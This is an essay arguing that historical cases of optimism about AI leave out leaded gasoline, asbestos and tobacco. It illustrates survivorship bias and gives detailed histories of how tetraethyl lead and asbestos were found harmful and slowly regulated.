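# Leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco as missing cases in historical arguments for AI optimism

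## The argument from past successes and the cases it omits

Some people who are hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI) argue from history that people learned to control earlier dangerous inventions and will probably learn to control AI too. They usually cite car crashes, air travel, nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer, and rarely mention leaded gasoline, asbestos or tobacco. These three products have sickened and killed people on a very large scale, and in each case doctors, scientists or factory inspectors reported the harm decades before most governments did much about it.

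In numbered steps, the optimistic argument runs like this:

1. New technologies have brought serious dangers before.
2. People brought those dangers under control.
3. AI is a new technology.
4. Therefore people will probably bring the dangers of AI under control.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 4 includes the word "probably" because it does not follow with certainty from the other three. How probable it is depends on how good the record behind step 2 is, and on whether AI resembles the technologies in that record closely enough for step 3 to support the conclusion. The history of leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco raises doubts about step 2, which gives no proportion or time limit. It could mean "people controlled nearly all of them within a few years" or "people controlled many of them, some after half a century and millions of deaths". The second reading justifies much less confidence.

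### The argument in use

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the argument from past successes in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* in July 2023. He listed fears about AI, including lost jobs, a swayed election and a machine that decides it no longer needs humans, and answered that people had dealt with the new threats created by earlier major innovations. His examples were cars, personal computers and the internet. After the first car crash, people adopted rules of the road instead of banning cars. Gates concluded that the best reason for believing that people can manage the risks "is that we have done it before".

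The press took the essay as reassurance. In TIME, *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) highlighted the remark that the future of AI is neither as grim as some people think nor as rosy as others think. In Fortune, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) also led with reassurance, but used a different precedent.

Taken literally, Gates's closing sentence means only that people *can* manage a risk, which is a weaker claim than that they *will*. Refiners could have left lead out of gasoline in the 1930s, but most kept adding it into the 1970s. The argument is reassuring only if people will manage the risk, so step 4 uses "will".

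Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has made a narrower version of the point about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (Bensinger, 2021) contains a list he wrote for a few friends in 2018. The first item is that alignment is "just a technical problem" and that humanity has a remarkably good record with those. He says such a record is possible because a single success makes ten thousand earlier failures irrelevant, while showing that a problem has no solution would require ruling out every clever idea that anybody might ever have.

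That reasoning is sound, but it bears much more on whether a solution exists than on whether people will adopt it in time. Lead, asbestos and tobacco were never mainly technical puzzles, since the remedy was to stop using the product or to use something else. Later in his list, Bensinger offers a partial answer when he compares alignment to the Moon landing and the Manhattan Project, as a job that one group can finish even if the rest of the world behaves foolishly. Readers can consistently set the three hazards aside if they accept that comparison, but not if they think safe AI will require many companies and governments to adopt something burdensome.

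Bensinger called the list "filtered evidence" because he had collected only considerations that favored optimism, as a corrective for people he thought too gloomy. When he posted it in December 2021, he was a bit more pessimistic than he had been in 2018.

### What Gates has since taken back

Gates no longer argues quite as he did in 2023. investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025) reproduces the key passage of an interview he gave to Wired in January 2025. He said that people who compare AI to electricity, tractors or microcomputers "don't get it", and that the thought that earlier technological revolutions all worked out "is no guide for this one". Eighteen months earlier, he had used personal computers, a newer name for microcomputers, as one of his three examples.

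On August 26, 2026, Gates published a long and much darker essay, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) presented as a warning of a grave threat to jobs and human life. On his own site, Gates (2026) put his demand directly under the headline of *The choices we make about AI now are critical*: "We need a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad." He thinks nobody has one, and Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as seeing no evidence that leaders, experts and communities "are confronting the challenges adequately". Gates also writes that he has wished for faster innovation all his life but now believes the world needs time to prepare. According to Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could permanently wipe out jobs* (2026), he would probably support a credible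 plan for slowing AI down worldwide, but he does not expect that to happen.

This withdraws less of the 2023 argument than the change of tone suggests. The passage closest to a retraction also appears in *Guest essay*, an abbreviated version published on another site. Gates says there that people underestimate AI partly because they draw analogies with past innovations. He calls those analogies "misleading" because, he argues, nobody has experience with a technology that can spread so quickly or that can think and move like a human. His example is employment. American workers moved from farms to offices over several generations, and the new jobs called for human thinking, which AI can substitute for.

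So Gates no longer uses the comparison to predict AI's effects, chiefly its effects on work. He thereby disputes step 3 of the numbered argument, that AI resembles what came before, but not step 2. In the abbreviated text he does not mention the 2023 essay, suggest that people handled earlier dangers badly or slowly, or bring up lead, asbestos or tobacco. News Anyway's *Gates AI Jobs Warning Goes Beyond White-Collar Work* (2026) reports that he still uses the celebrated successes as models, for a new international organization patterned on nuclear-weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties.

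The two essays are compatible. Someone could believe that people can manage new dangers if they have the time and the institutions, and also that they currently have neither for AI. But the later essay no longer supports a forecast that things will probably go well, because Gates now says a good outcome depends on leaders acting soon.

### Reference classes and survivors

Two ideas from statistics help in judging arguments from past successes. Suppose twenty restaurants opened on one street five years ago, and eight are still in business. A cook who wants to open another can use them to estimate her chances. The twenty restaurants are her *reference class*, the past cases she treats as comparable to her own. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. Here eight in twenty, or 40 percent, lasted five years, so she can start from that estimate and adjust it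 for whatever is unusual about her plans.

Now suppose she skips the records and walks down the street, talking to the owners she finds. All eight will tell her that their restaurants survived, so she will calculate a base rate of 100 percent. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging only from successful cases because the others are no longer visible. She would have no reason to suspect the error from these conversations, since every owner is telling the truth.

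The bias most clearly weakens a related argument for optimism, which starts from exaggerated fears instead of successful control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He traced the fear of technology to the myth of Prometheus, who brought fire to humans, and suggested that the benefits of most new technologies, perhaps all, far exceed the dangers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued similarly in the 2023 Munk Debate on AI. He said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. On this view, people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

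Fire, writing, printing and trains were all feared, and all turned out safe enough to keep. Anyone who looks for mistaken warnings will find technologies like these. Airships are left out because the people who thought them too dangerous for mass transport were right. The examples therefore show only that people overestimate the dangers of technologies *that turn out to be safe*. To apply this to AI, one would first have to know that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the question in dispute.

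A reasonable answer is that fire and engines were not safe at first either. Engines set many vehicles alight before engineers developed firewalls and fire-suppression systems, so a list of surviving technologies is partly a list of things that people made safe by trial and error. On this view, the survivors are evidence of a skill. The argument is strongest where people notice mistakes quickly. An engine fire is obvious within seconds, but asbestos can take decades to make a person ill, and an engineer who waits for that evidence will have exposed a generation of workers before learning of the error.

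An optimist might also say that new technologies are now safer from the start because societies have regulators they lacked in the age of steam. That may be partly true, but it depends on whether existing rules fit AI, which needs its own evidence. Gates now thinks that none of them fit well enough because nobody designed current institutions for a technology that spreads so fast and affects so much of life.

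One version of the argument points out that people once worried about coffee. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied by naming tobacco and leaded gasoline, two products that people were right to worry about. Such examples show that some feared products did prove harmful, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. Someone who listed only airships, lead and cigarettes and concluded that new technologies usually end in disaster would be making the same mistake of counting only one kind of case. Estimating a base rate would require a fair count of both the harmful and the harmless cases.

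### The fuel in the car example

Gates's first example, the car, itself includes one of the missing cases, because cars ran on leaded gasoline for much of the twentieth century. The familiar story of car safety is about crashes and measures such as speed limits, driving tests, drunk-driving laws and seat belts. Anyone who cites the car as a danger that people learned to manage is therefore describing how they handled one of at least two large dangers.

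An argument from past successes can include cars and omit leaded gasoline without anyone meaning to hide it. A crash has a time, a place and visible victims, while lead from exhaust pipes did its damage slowly, to people who had no means of noticing it. Cars are also still here and the additive is almost gone, so a list of technologies that people use today will include cars and leave out leaded gasoline.

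Leaded gasoline contains tetraethyl lead, a compound that refiners began adding in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. The exhaust left lead in air, soil and people's blood, and lead is especially harmful to children's developing brains. Public-health scientists objected within a few years, but leaded gasoline was sold for ordinary cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop.

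Asbestos is a group of fibrous, heat-resistant minerals that manufacturers put into insulation, cement and brake linings. Its dust scars the lungs and causes cancers that may appear decades later. A British factory inspector described the damage to workers' health in 1898. Many countries have since banned asbestos, but others still mine and use it.

Most tobacco deaths come from cigarettes, which cause lung cancer, heart disease and many other illnesses. Machines made cigarettes cheap from the 1880s on. Researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but cigarette companies disputed it for decades. Cigarettes remain legal almost everywhere, though smoking has declined in many countries.

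The widespread harm from tobacco and asbestos came from industrial products, such as the machine-rolled cigarette and the asbestos-cement sheet, that companies developed and sold in enormous quantities. This weakens the objection that tobacco, a plant, and asbestos, a rock, don't belong in a reference class of new technologies. The optimists' own examples, which include nuclear weapons, airliners and refrigerants that thin the ozone layer, also have little in common.

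The critic has more trouble with the reply that the three hazards do not flatly contradict step 2. People took lead out of gasoline for cars, many countries banned asbestos, and smoking has fallen a long way in places where half of all men once smoked. An optimist who looks only at where each hazard stands in those countries today can add all three to the list of successes without changing the argument.

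## Leaded gasoline: how it poisoned people and how it was phased out

Of the three, leaded gasoline has the best claim to a place on a list of successes, because no country now sells it for ordinary cars. Ending those sales took almost 99 years from the first serious warning. For about forty of those years, the companies behind the lead additive paid for nearly all the research on its health effects. When American regulators acted, one of their reasons was that lead ruined catalytic converters, which were then a new part of the exhaust system.

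### How the lead got from engines into people

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. The flame spreads across the cylinder, and the hot gas pushes the piston back down. The harder the piston compresses the mixture, the more work the engine gets from each gallon, so engineers want high compression. But compression also heats the mixture, and beyond a certain point the part the flame has not yet reached explodes on its own. Drivers hear a metallic rattle called knock, and repeated knocking can damage the engine.

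According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), told a meeting in Washington that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline. Higher compression would help, but it made engines knock, which drivers would not accept. His team tried one additive after another and found that iodine worked. In 1921 his assistant Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead also worked, and that one part in 1,300 parts of gasoline was enough.

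A molecule of tetraethyl lead is a lead atom joined to four short hydrocarbon groups, which let it dissolve in gasoline. In the hot cylinder the molecule breaks apart, and the lead combines with oxygen to form a mist of lead oxide. The unburned fuel is also breaking into reactive pieces called radicals, which attack other molecules and so make more radicals. The lead oxide removes enough radicals to slow this chain reaction, so the flame reaches the unburned mixture before it can explode by itself.

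To keep lead oxide from coating the valves and spark plugs, the makers mixed in compounds of bromine and chlorine, which turned the lead into salts that left the cylinder as vapor. The lead additive was practical only because the car blew most of its lead out of the tailpipe, where the vapor cooled into fine dust.

People breathed in the finest particles, which pass through the lungs into the blood. Much of the rest settled on streets and soil, and small children swallowed it when they put their hands in their mouths. The body treats lead much like calcium, so most of the lead it retains ends up in the bones. Blood loses half its lead in about a month, but bone holds lead for decades and slowly releases it back into the blood, faster during pregnancy or illness. Doctors knew much of this early on. Joseph Aub of Harvard Medical School told the 1925 meeting that bones hold practically all the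 lead a body stores, and that small doses add up.

Lead's resemblance to calcium also explains part of the damage it does to the brain. Nerve cells use calcium to release the chemicals that carry signals between them, and lead interferes with that release. In a young child, those signals help to determine which connections in the brain survive, so disrupting them can have permanent effects. Children also take in more lead than adults. They absorb a larger share of what they swallow, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a case study of New Zealand, and they eat, drink and breathe more for their weight. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, list weaker thinking, short attention spans and disruptive behavior among the effects. They report no level of exposure that appears safe for a developing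 brain.

Pure tetraethyl lead acts differently from exhaust dust. It passes through the skin, dissolves in fat and quickly reaches the brain, where it can cause hallucinations, delirium and death within days. Factory workers were exposed to the pure liquid, and everyone else to the dust. This difference mattered in the 1920s because better gloves and ventilation could protect the workers but not people in the street.

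### The warnings of 1922 to 1925

In October 1922, almost four months before leaded gasoline went on sale, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, wrote to the assistant surgeon general about "a serious menace to the public health". His letter can count as the early warning in this history, meaning the first documented, reasoned claim by a qualified person that the product would cause serious harm. The historians Rosner and Markowitz, who worked from the official correspondence, report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. But the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He advised relying on the industry for data.

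The industry had no experimental data. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming wrote to Pierre du Pont, the chairman of GM, and Midgley replied on December 30, 1922 that GM had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has ...". He still expected the average street to be so free of lead that nobody could detect it. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison", according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Midgley himself spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning.

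GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. In 1924 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, gained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Rosner and Markowitz also found that bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their own letters, in case the newspapers got hold of them.

Between October 26 and October 30, 1924, five men died after working with tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the product "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned its sale. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, editor of the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, called the report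 inadequate. According to Needleman and Gee, critics thought the tests used too few animals and exposed them for too short a time.

Under this pressure, Ethyl suspended sales in early May 1925, and Cumming called scientists, companies and labor groups to a one-day conference on May 20. He told them at the start that he had no power to ban the product, because no federal law covered it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that federal law would have covered gasoline if it were a food.

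The companies argued that America's industrial progress depended on the additive. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl and Standard Oil, called it an "apparent gift of God". Several doctors tried to move the discussion from the factories to car exhaust. Aub calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but before sales resumed he wanted proof that it would not. Henderson estimated that someone working in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day, half the daily dose that one authority thought almost certain to cause poisoning over time. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, thought the day's evidence had clearly shown a hazard, and that only long, careful study could show how large it was.

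Public-health professionals were divided. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no reason to stop sales. Rosner and Markowitz conclude that most public-health professionals wanted firm proof of harm before any ban. But the statistics were a poor test, because leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months and few doctors could recognize mild lead poisoning.

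Henderson made his best-known prediction in a speech on April 21, 1925, a month before the conference (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He said conditions would grow worse so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". By the mid-1930s, at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead. Aub's figure of 50,000 tons proved too low, as American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year by 1973.

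### The alcohol alternative

Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked the chemists at the conference to find a substitute for tetraethyl lead. She reminded them of a solvent that British factories had used to coat the wings of warplanes. It made about 92 workers ill and killed 12, about as many as had died in the tetraethyl lead plants by the time of the conference. British chemists replaced the solvent in 1917, when Britain badly needed planes.

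Alcohol was a possible alternative to tetraethyl lead. In October 1921 Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline blended with 30 percent alcohol, and he praised the fuel to the engineers he met there. Kettering mentioned at the conference that alcohols allowed high compression without knock. Yet in April 1925 both men had publicly insisted that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knock. Kovarik explains in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that historians could hardly check such claims until 1991, when Midgley's office files became public.

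The claim was wrong about the chemistry, but GM had an economic argument. Midgley estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. An effective blend needed 20 or 30 percent alcohol, whereas less than a tenth of one percent of tetraethyl lead was enough. A 20 percent blend would have required 3 billion gallons of alcohol a year, based on the 15 billion gallons of gasoline in Aub's calculation. Perhaps the industry could not have supplied that much in 1925. Cumming had intended the conference to discuss alternatives, possibly for several days, but it adjourned the same afternoon without examining their cost or supply.

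### Kehoe and the burden of proof

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts, which had about seven months to do its work. Its investigators examined 252 men: drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline, others who did not, and workers from two plants with known lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled it. Sales resumed in 1926.

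All 252 subjects were working men, and none of the drivers had used the fuel for more than about two years, so the study could not have detected slow damage to children. The committee recognized part of this weakness. It warned that longer use might produce less obvious chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for continuing research under the surgeon general. That research never took place. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM paid for and carried out all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next forty years.

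Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist who advised Ethyl, directed most of that work. In 1925 he had promised the conference that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, a product so useful should not be thrown away "on the basis of opinions". M. DeM. Touart, a New York hospital director, proposed at the same meeting that Ethyl withhold the fuel until somebody proved it safe.

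Neither rule is absurd. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, objected privately that a strict demand for safety would rule out a thousand other useful poisons. But Kehoe's rule protects people only if someone looks hard for the harm, and after 1926 the people with the money to look stood to lose if they found it. GM, DuPont and Ethyl founded a laboratory for Kehoe with $130,000, and he later became an officer of GM.

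His main argument rested on control groups, the unexposed subjects used for comparison. At the conference he reported that his untreated guinea pigs contained about as much lead as those he had painted with leaded gasoline. Dust from returned cans of the additive had drifted into their room. He had also found lead in the excretions of men from Columbus, Ohio, who had no known exposure, and he later found it in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that lead was naturally present in the human body and harmless in small amounts.

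Kehoe's critics also made a mistake. Edsall and Aub insisted that ordinary people do not have lead in their excretions, and Edsall dismissed Kehoe's result as a technical error. Kehoe was right that lead was nearly everywhere, but he wrongly assumed that it was natural because it was common, and therefore safe. His critics could not expose this error while they denied his measurement.

Official support made the position hard to attack. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging Ethyl's fuel and described the fuel as entirely safe. According to Hansard (1928), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister told members that there was no definite evidence of injury and that he would take no action while he considered further inquiries. When a member asked, the minister did not know that Switzerland had prohibited the additive in 1925. A British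 committee approved leaded gasoline in 1930 after taking advice from Kehoe and Cumming.

### Patterson, Needleman and the blood surveys

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution by accident. In the 1950s he calculated the age of the Earth, about 4.5 billion years, from the proportions of different lead isotopes in rocks and meteorites. Lead from the air and the laboratory kept contaminating his samples, so he learned to take extreme care to keep it out, and he began to wonder where it came from.

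In a 1965 article, Patterson compared the amount of lead in modern people with the amount they would contain if they took in only the lead that rock, soil and water naturally supply. He estimated that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. His group later refined the comparison using mummies, deep-sea fish and dated layers of Greenland ice. Needleman and Gee report that the group eventually estimated the modern level at about 600 times the pre-industrial one. Patterson proposed calling modern levels "typical" instead of "normal".

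This undermined Kehoe's argument from control groups. If everyone carried hundreds of times the natural amount of lead, the Mexican farmers were not an unexposed group, and comparing factory workers with them would hide any harm both groups had suffered. The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article, and he recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Afterwards Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him. Patterson had shown that modern exposure was unnatural but not that it injured anyone, so Kehoe could still testify at a Senate hearing in 1966 that he knew of no evidence of a danger to public health.

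Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, studied whether lead harmed children who had no obvious lead poisoning. Earlier researchers had often missed exposed children whose blood levels had since fallen, because a blood test shows only recent exposure. Needleman instead measured the lead in milk teeth, which store it as bone does and can be collected when children shed them. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a study of first and second graders in two towns near Boston, more than 2,000 of whom gave teeth. The researchers compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. No child in either group had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test, after adjusting for differences such as their parents' education and intelligence. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, had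 also rated the children for traits such as distractibility, and the share of poor ratings rose steadily with the amount of lead in the teeth.

A study like this cannot rule out every other difference between families, and two psychologists later accused Needleman of choosing his subjects and his statistics to get the result. A federal inquiry ended in 1994 with a finding of errors but no misconduct. Since Needleman is also a co-author of the main history used here, readers may want to discount its account of his opponents somewhat. They have less reason to doubt the finding. In 2005 an international team combined seven studies that had followed children over time, and found that the first 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood cost more IQ points than the next 10. (A microgram is a millionth of a gram, and a deciliter is a tenth of a liter.)

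A US government survey that tested the blood of a representative sample of the population provided evidence that the lead came from gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Old paint, the other main suspected source, could not have disappeared from millions of walls in four years. Lead in city air also fell along with lead in gasoline.

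Average blood lead in American children continued to fall, from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Gasoline does not account for all of the decline, because manufacturers were also taking lead out of food-can solder and house paint. Over the same decades and since, US health authorities repeatedly lowered the level they considered high in a child, from 60 micrograms per deciliter in the 1960s to 3.5 in 2021. The average American child in 1976 had about four times the 2021 level.

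### The American phase-out and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by about 90 percent. GM, which had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, announced that it would do so with catalytic converters. A converter passes exhaust over a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal, where the pollutants react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops the reaction, and a few tanks of leaded gasoline can ruin a converter. GM therefore needed unleaded fuel for its new cars.

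The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued two rules in 1973. The first required large gas stations to offer unleaded gasoline by mid-1974, in time for the first cars with catalytic converters. It protected the converters but let older cars keep using leaded gasoline. The second, issued that December, limited the lead in all gasoline to protect health, with a target of half a gram per gallon within five years. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe how they drafted this health rule and stress how much it depended on independent scientists. According to Needleman and Gee, the EPA's medical officers wanted a separate health rule because they feared that lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum.

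The industry fought the second rule. An advertisement in *The New York Times* claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first. In 1976 a federal appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that under the Clean Air Act, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The Supreme Court let the ruling stand.

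This was half a century after the conference and three years before Needleman published his tooth study. The EPA had suggestive evidence about low doses but not proof. The strict proof that Kehoe had demanded came only after the government had decided to act without it. Some of the best evidence was the fall in blood lead, which researchers could observe only because refiners were already removing lead from gasoline.

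It is harder to settle how much credit the converter deserves. Mielke considers it the real reason for the change, and finds it ironic that lead had to poison a machine first. The converter does seem to explain the timing, since nothing in Kehoe's field had led the government to act in four decades. But converters alone would have removed lead only as fast as people scrapped their old cars. The later cuts were made for health reasons. In March 1985 the EPA, citing the new blood data, lowered the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, effective January 1, 1986. A full ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles followed on January 1, 1996. The United States adopted its first health-based limit 51 years after Clark's letter and banned the fuel 73 years after it.

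### Europe, the rest of the world and aviation

Germany moved faster than the United States in limiting the lead in gasoline, to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. It did so on scientific advice and with little public pressure. Britain, home to Europe's largest plant for lead additives, planned a slower reduction and then postponed it. In 1981 the British government adopted the 0.15 limit but decided against unleaded fuel.

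It reversed that decision in April 1983, half an hour after a royal commission recommended unleaded gasoline for all new cars. A well-funded campaign called CLEAR had made children's health a public issue, and an election was close. Other European governments might still have refused, but Germans had become alarmed about dying forests, which they blamed partly on car exhaust, and their government now wanted catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Nigel Haigh, whose account of these events appears in Needleman and Gee, calls it pure chance that the two concerns coincided, and asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead. The resulting European law of 1985 required every member state to have unleaded gasoline on sale by October 1989. The European Union ended general sales of leaded gasoline in 2000, with temporary exemptions for a few countries.

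Most poorer countries were still using leaded gasoline then. In 2002 the United Nations launched a partnership with governments and companies to complete the phase-out by 2008. The last sales, in Algeria, ended in July 2021, 13 years late. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* still gives the partnership great credit, and calls the original decision to add lead a catastrophe for global health. Much of the lead remains in city soil, where wind still stirs it up and children get it on their hands.

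As of October 2026, small planes with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline, because many of those engines need a fuel that strongly resists knock, and engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on the road. Jets burn unleaded kerosene. Piston planes are now the largest source of lead emissions to the air in the United States, accounting for about 70 percent. The EPA formally concluded in October 2023 that these emissions endanger public health, but that finding does not ban the fuel. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded substitute for essentially the whole American piston fleet in 2022, though few airports sell it and some owners worry that it damages seals and paint. The government and the industry aim to eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires American airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until then or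 until a suitable replacement is available.

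## Asbestos: how it causes disease and why bans remain partial

Nobody sells leaded gasoline for ordinary cars any more, but mines in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still produced about a million metric tons of asbestos in 2025. About 70 countries have banned asbestos. Britain did so in 1999, 101 years after a British factory inspector described what the dust did to workers. Whether asbestos is under control therefore depends on the country, and on whether the question is about new asbestos or asbestos already in buildings.

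### What the fibers are and why industry wanted them

Asbestos is a trade name for six silicate minerals that grow as bundles of fibers. The bundles split lengthwise into thinner and thinner fibers, the finest hundreds of times thinner than a human hair. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has curly fibers and makes up most of the asbestos ever mined. It is the only type with significant commercial use this century, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). The other five types, the amphiboles, have straight, needle-like fibers. They include crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos).

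Asbestos fibers do not burn, conduct little heat, resist most chemicals and bend enough to be spun and woven. Engineers wrapped them around boilers and steam pipes, carmakers put them in brake linings, and builders mixed them into cement to make cheap roofing sheets that did not burn or rot. Fire safety was a real benefit. In December 1903 about 600 people died in a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, where the safety curtain jammed, and for decades afterward theaters hung asbestos curtains between the stage and the audience. It is hard to say how many lives such uses saved, but anyone who wanted a ban in 1930 would have had to propose a substitute for uses such as insulating a ship's boiler.

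Manufacturers found substitutes for asbestos one product at a time. Glass-fiber insulation was on sale by the late 1930s, and Flanagan's current list of substitutes includes ceramic, steel and carbon fibers and several plastics.

### How the fibers cause disease

The nose and upper airways trap most dust, but asbestos fibers are thin enough to reach the tiny sacs where blood picks up oxygen. Cells called macrophages normally engulf and clear particles there, but a macrophage cannot close around a fiber longer than itself, roughly a fiftieth of a millimeter. Instead it leaks enzymes and reactive forms of oxygen into the surrounding tissue, causing inflammation that can last for years because the long fibers stay in place.

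Asbestosis is the scarring that this inflammation leaves. The walls of the air sacs thicken and stiffen, so less oxygen gets through, and patients become short of breath, at first when climbing stairs and eventually even at rest. The disease usually requires heavy exposure, and no treatment reverses it.

Lung cancer begins when the same reactive oxygen damages the DNA of lung cells. Fibers can also tangle with chromosomes while a cell divides. Smoking greatly increases the risk. A 1979 study compared American insulation workers with men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. The death rate from lung cancer was about 5 times as high among insulators who had never smoked, about 11 times as high among smokers outside the trade, and about 53 times as high among insulators who smoked. Later research on insulators found that smoking and asbestos had a smaller joint effect in men without asbestosis.

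Mesothelioma is a cancer of the thin membrane around the lungs or abdominal organs. Asbestos fibers reach this membrane by moving outward through the tissue. The disease is very rare in people never exposed to asbestos, but comparatively small exposures can cause it. Most patients die within about 18 months of diagnosis.

These diseases typically appear 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes the dust, with mesothelioma usually the slowest. Scar tissue builds up gradually, and a cell needs several separate mutations to become cancerous, each of which may take years. In 1982, Julian Peto and colleagues found that the mesothelioma death rate among insulation workers rose with roughly the 3.2 power of the years since first exposure, which made the yearly risk about nine times higher at 40 years than at 20. On this formula, a given exposure is also more dangerous to a child than to an adult,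 because the child has more decades left to develop the disease.

The main remaining scientific dispute is about chrysotile. Its fibers break up in the lung within weeks or months, while amphibole fibers can last for decades, and the companies that sell it say people can use it safely if they control the dust. Chrysotile is less potent than the amphiboles. Hodgson and Darnton combined the available worker studies in 2000 and estimated that, at the same exposure, amosite carries about 100 times the mesothelioma risk of chrysotile, and crocidolite about 500 times. They found a much smaller gap for lung cancer. But a less potent carcinogen can still kill many people if industry uses millions of tons of it, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency concludes that every type of asbestos causes both cancers.

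### The first warnings and the rules of 1931

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, included asbestos work among the dusty trades in her report for 1898. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass, and Deane wrote that it had injured people wherever it hung in the air of a workroom. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, treats this as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. However, Deane had no figures on how many workers were sick, and her report did not lead to any regulation.

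A London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee in 1906 about a patient who had died of scarred lungs six years earlier. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray believed factories had since dealt with the dust, and the committee did not add asbestos to the list of causes for which sick workers could claim compensation.

In 1930, two government inspectors, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported on the asbestos textile industry. Merewether examined 363 workers and found scarred lungs in 95 of them, or 26 percent. None of the 89 people with less than five years in the trade had the disease, compared with about a quarter of those with five to nine years, about half of those with 15 to 19, and 17 of the 21 with 20 years or more. This pattern is difficult to explain except by the dust. The true rates were probably higher,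 in another case of survivorship bias, because Merewether examined only people still at work and many of the sickest had already left.

Parliament and the factory department acted quickly by the standards of this history. The Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 required exhaust ventilation at the dustiest machines, and related measures gave textile workers medical examinations and compensation. But the rules covered only certain manufacturing processes. They did not protect the men who sawed, mixed and fitted finished insulation in shipyards, power stations and buildings. Britain did not extend proper controls to most of these men until 1970.

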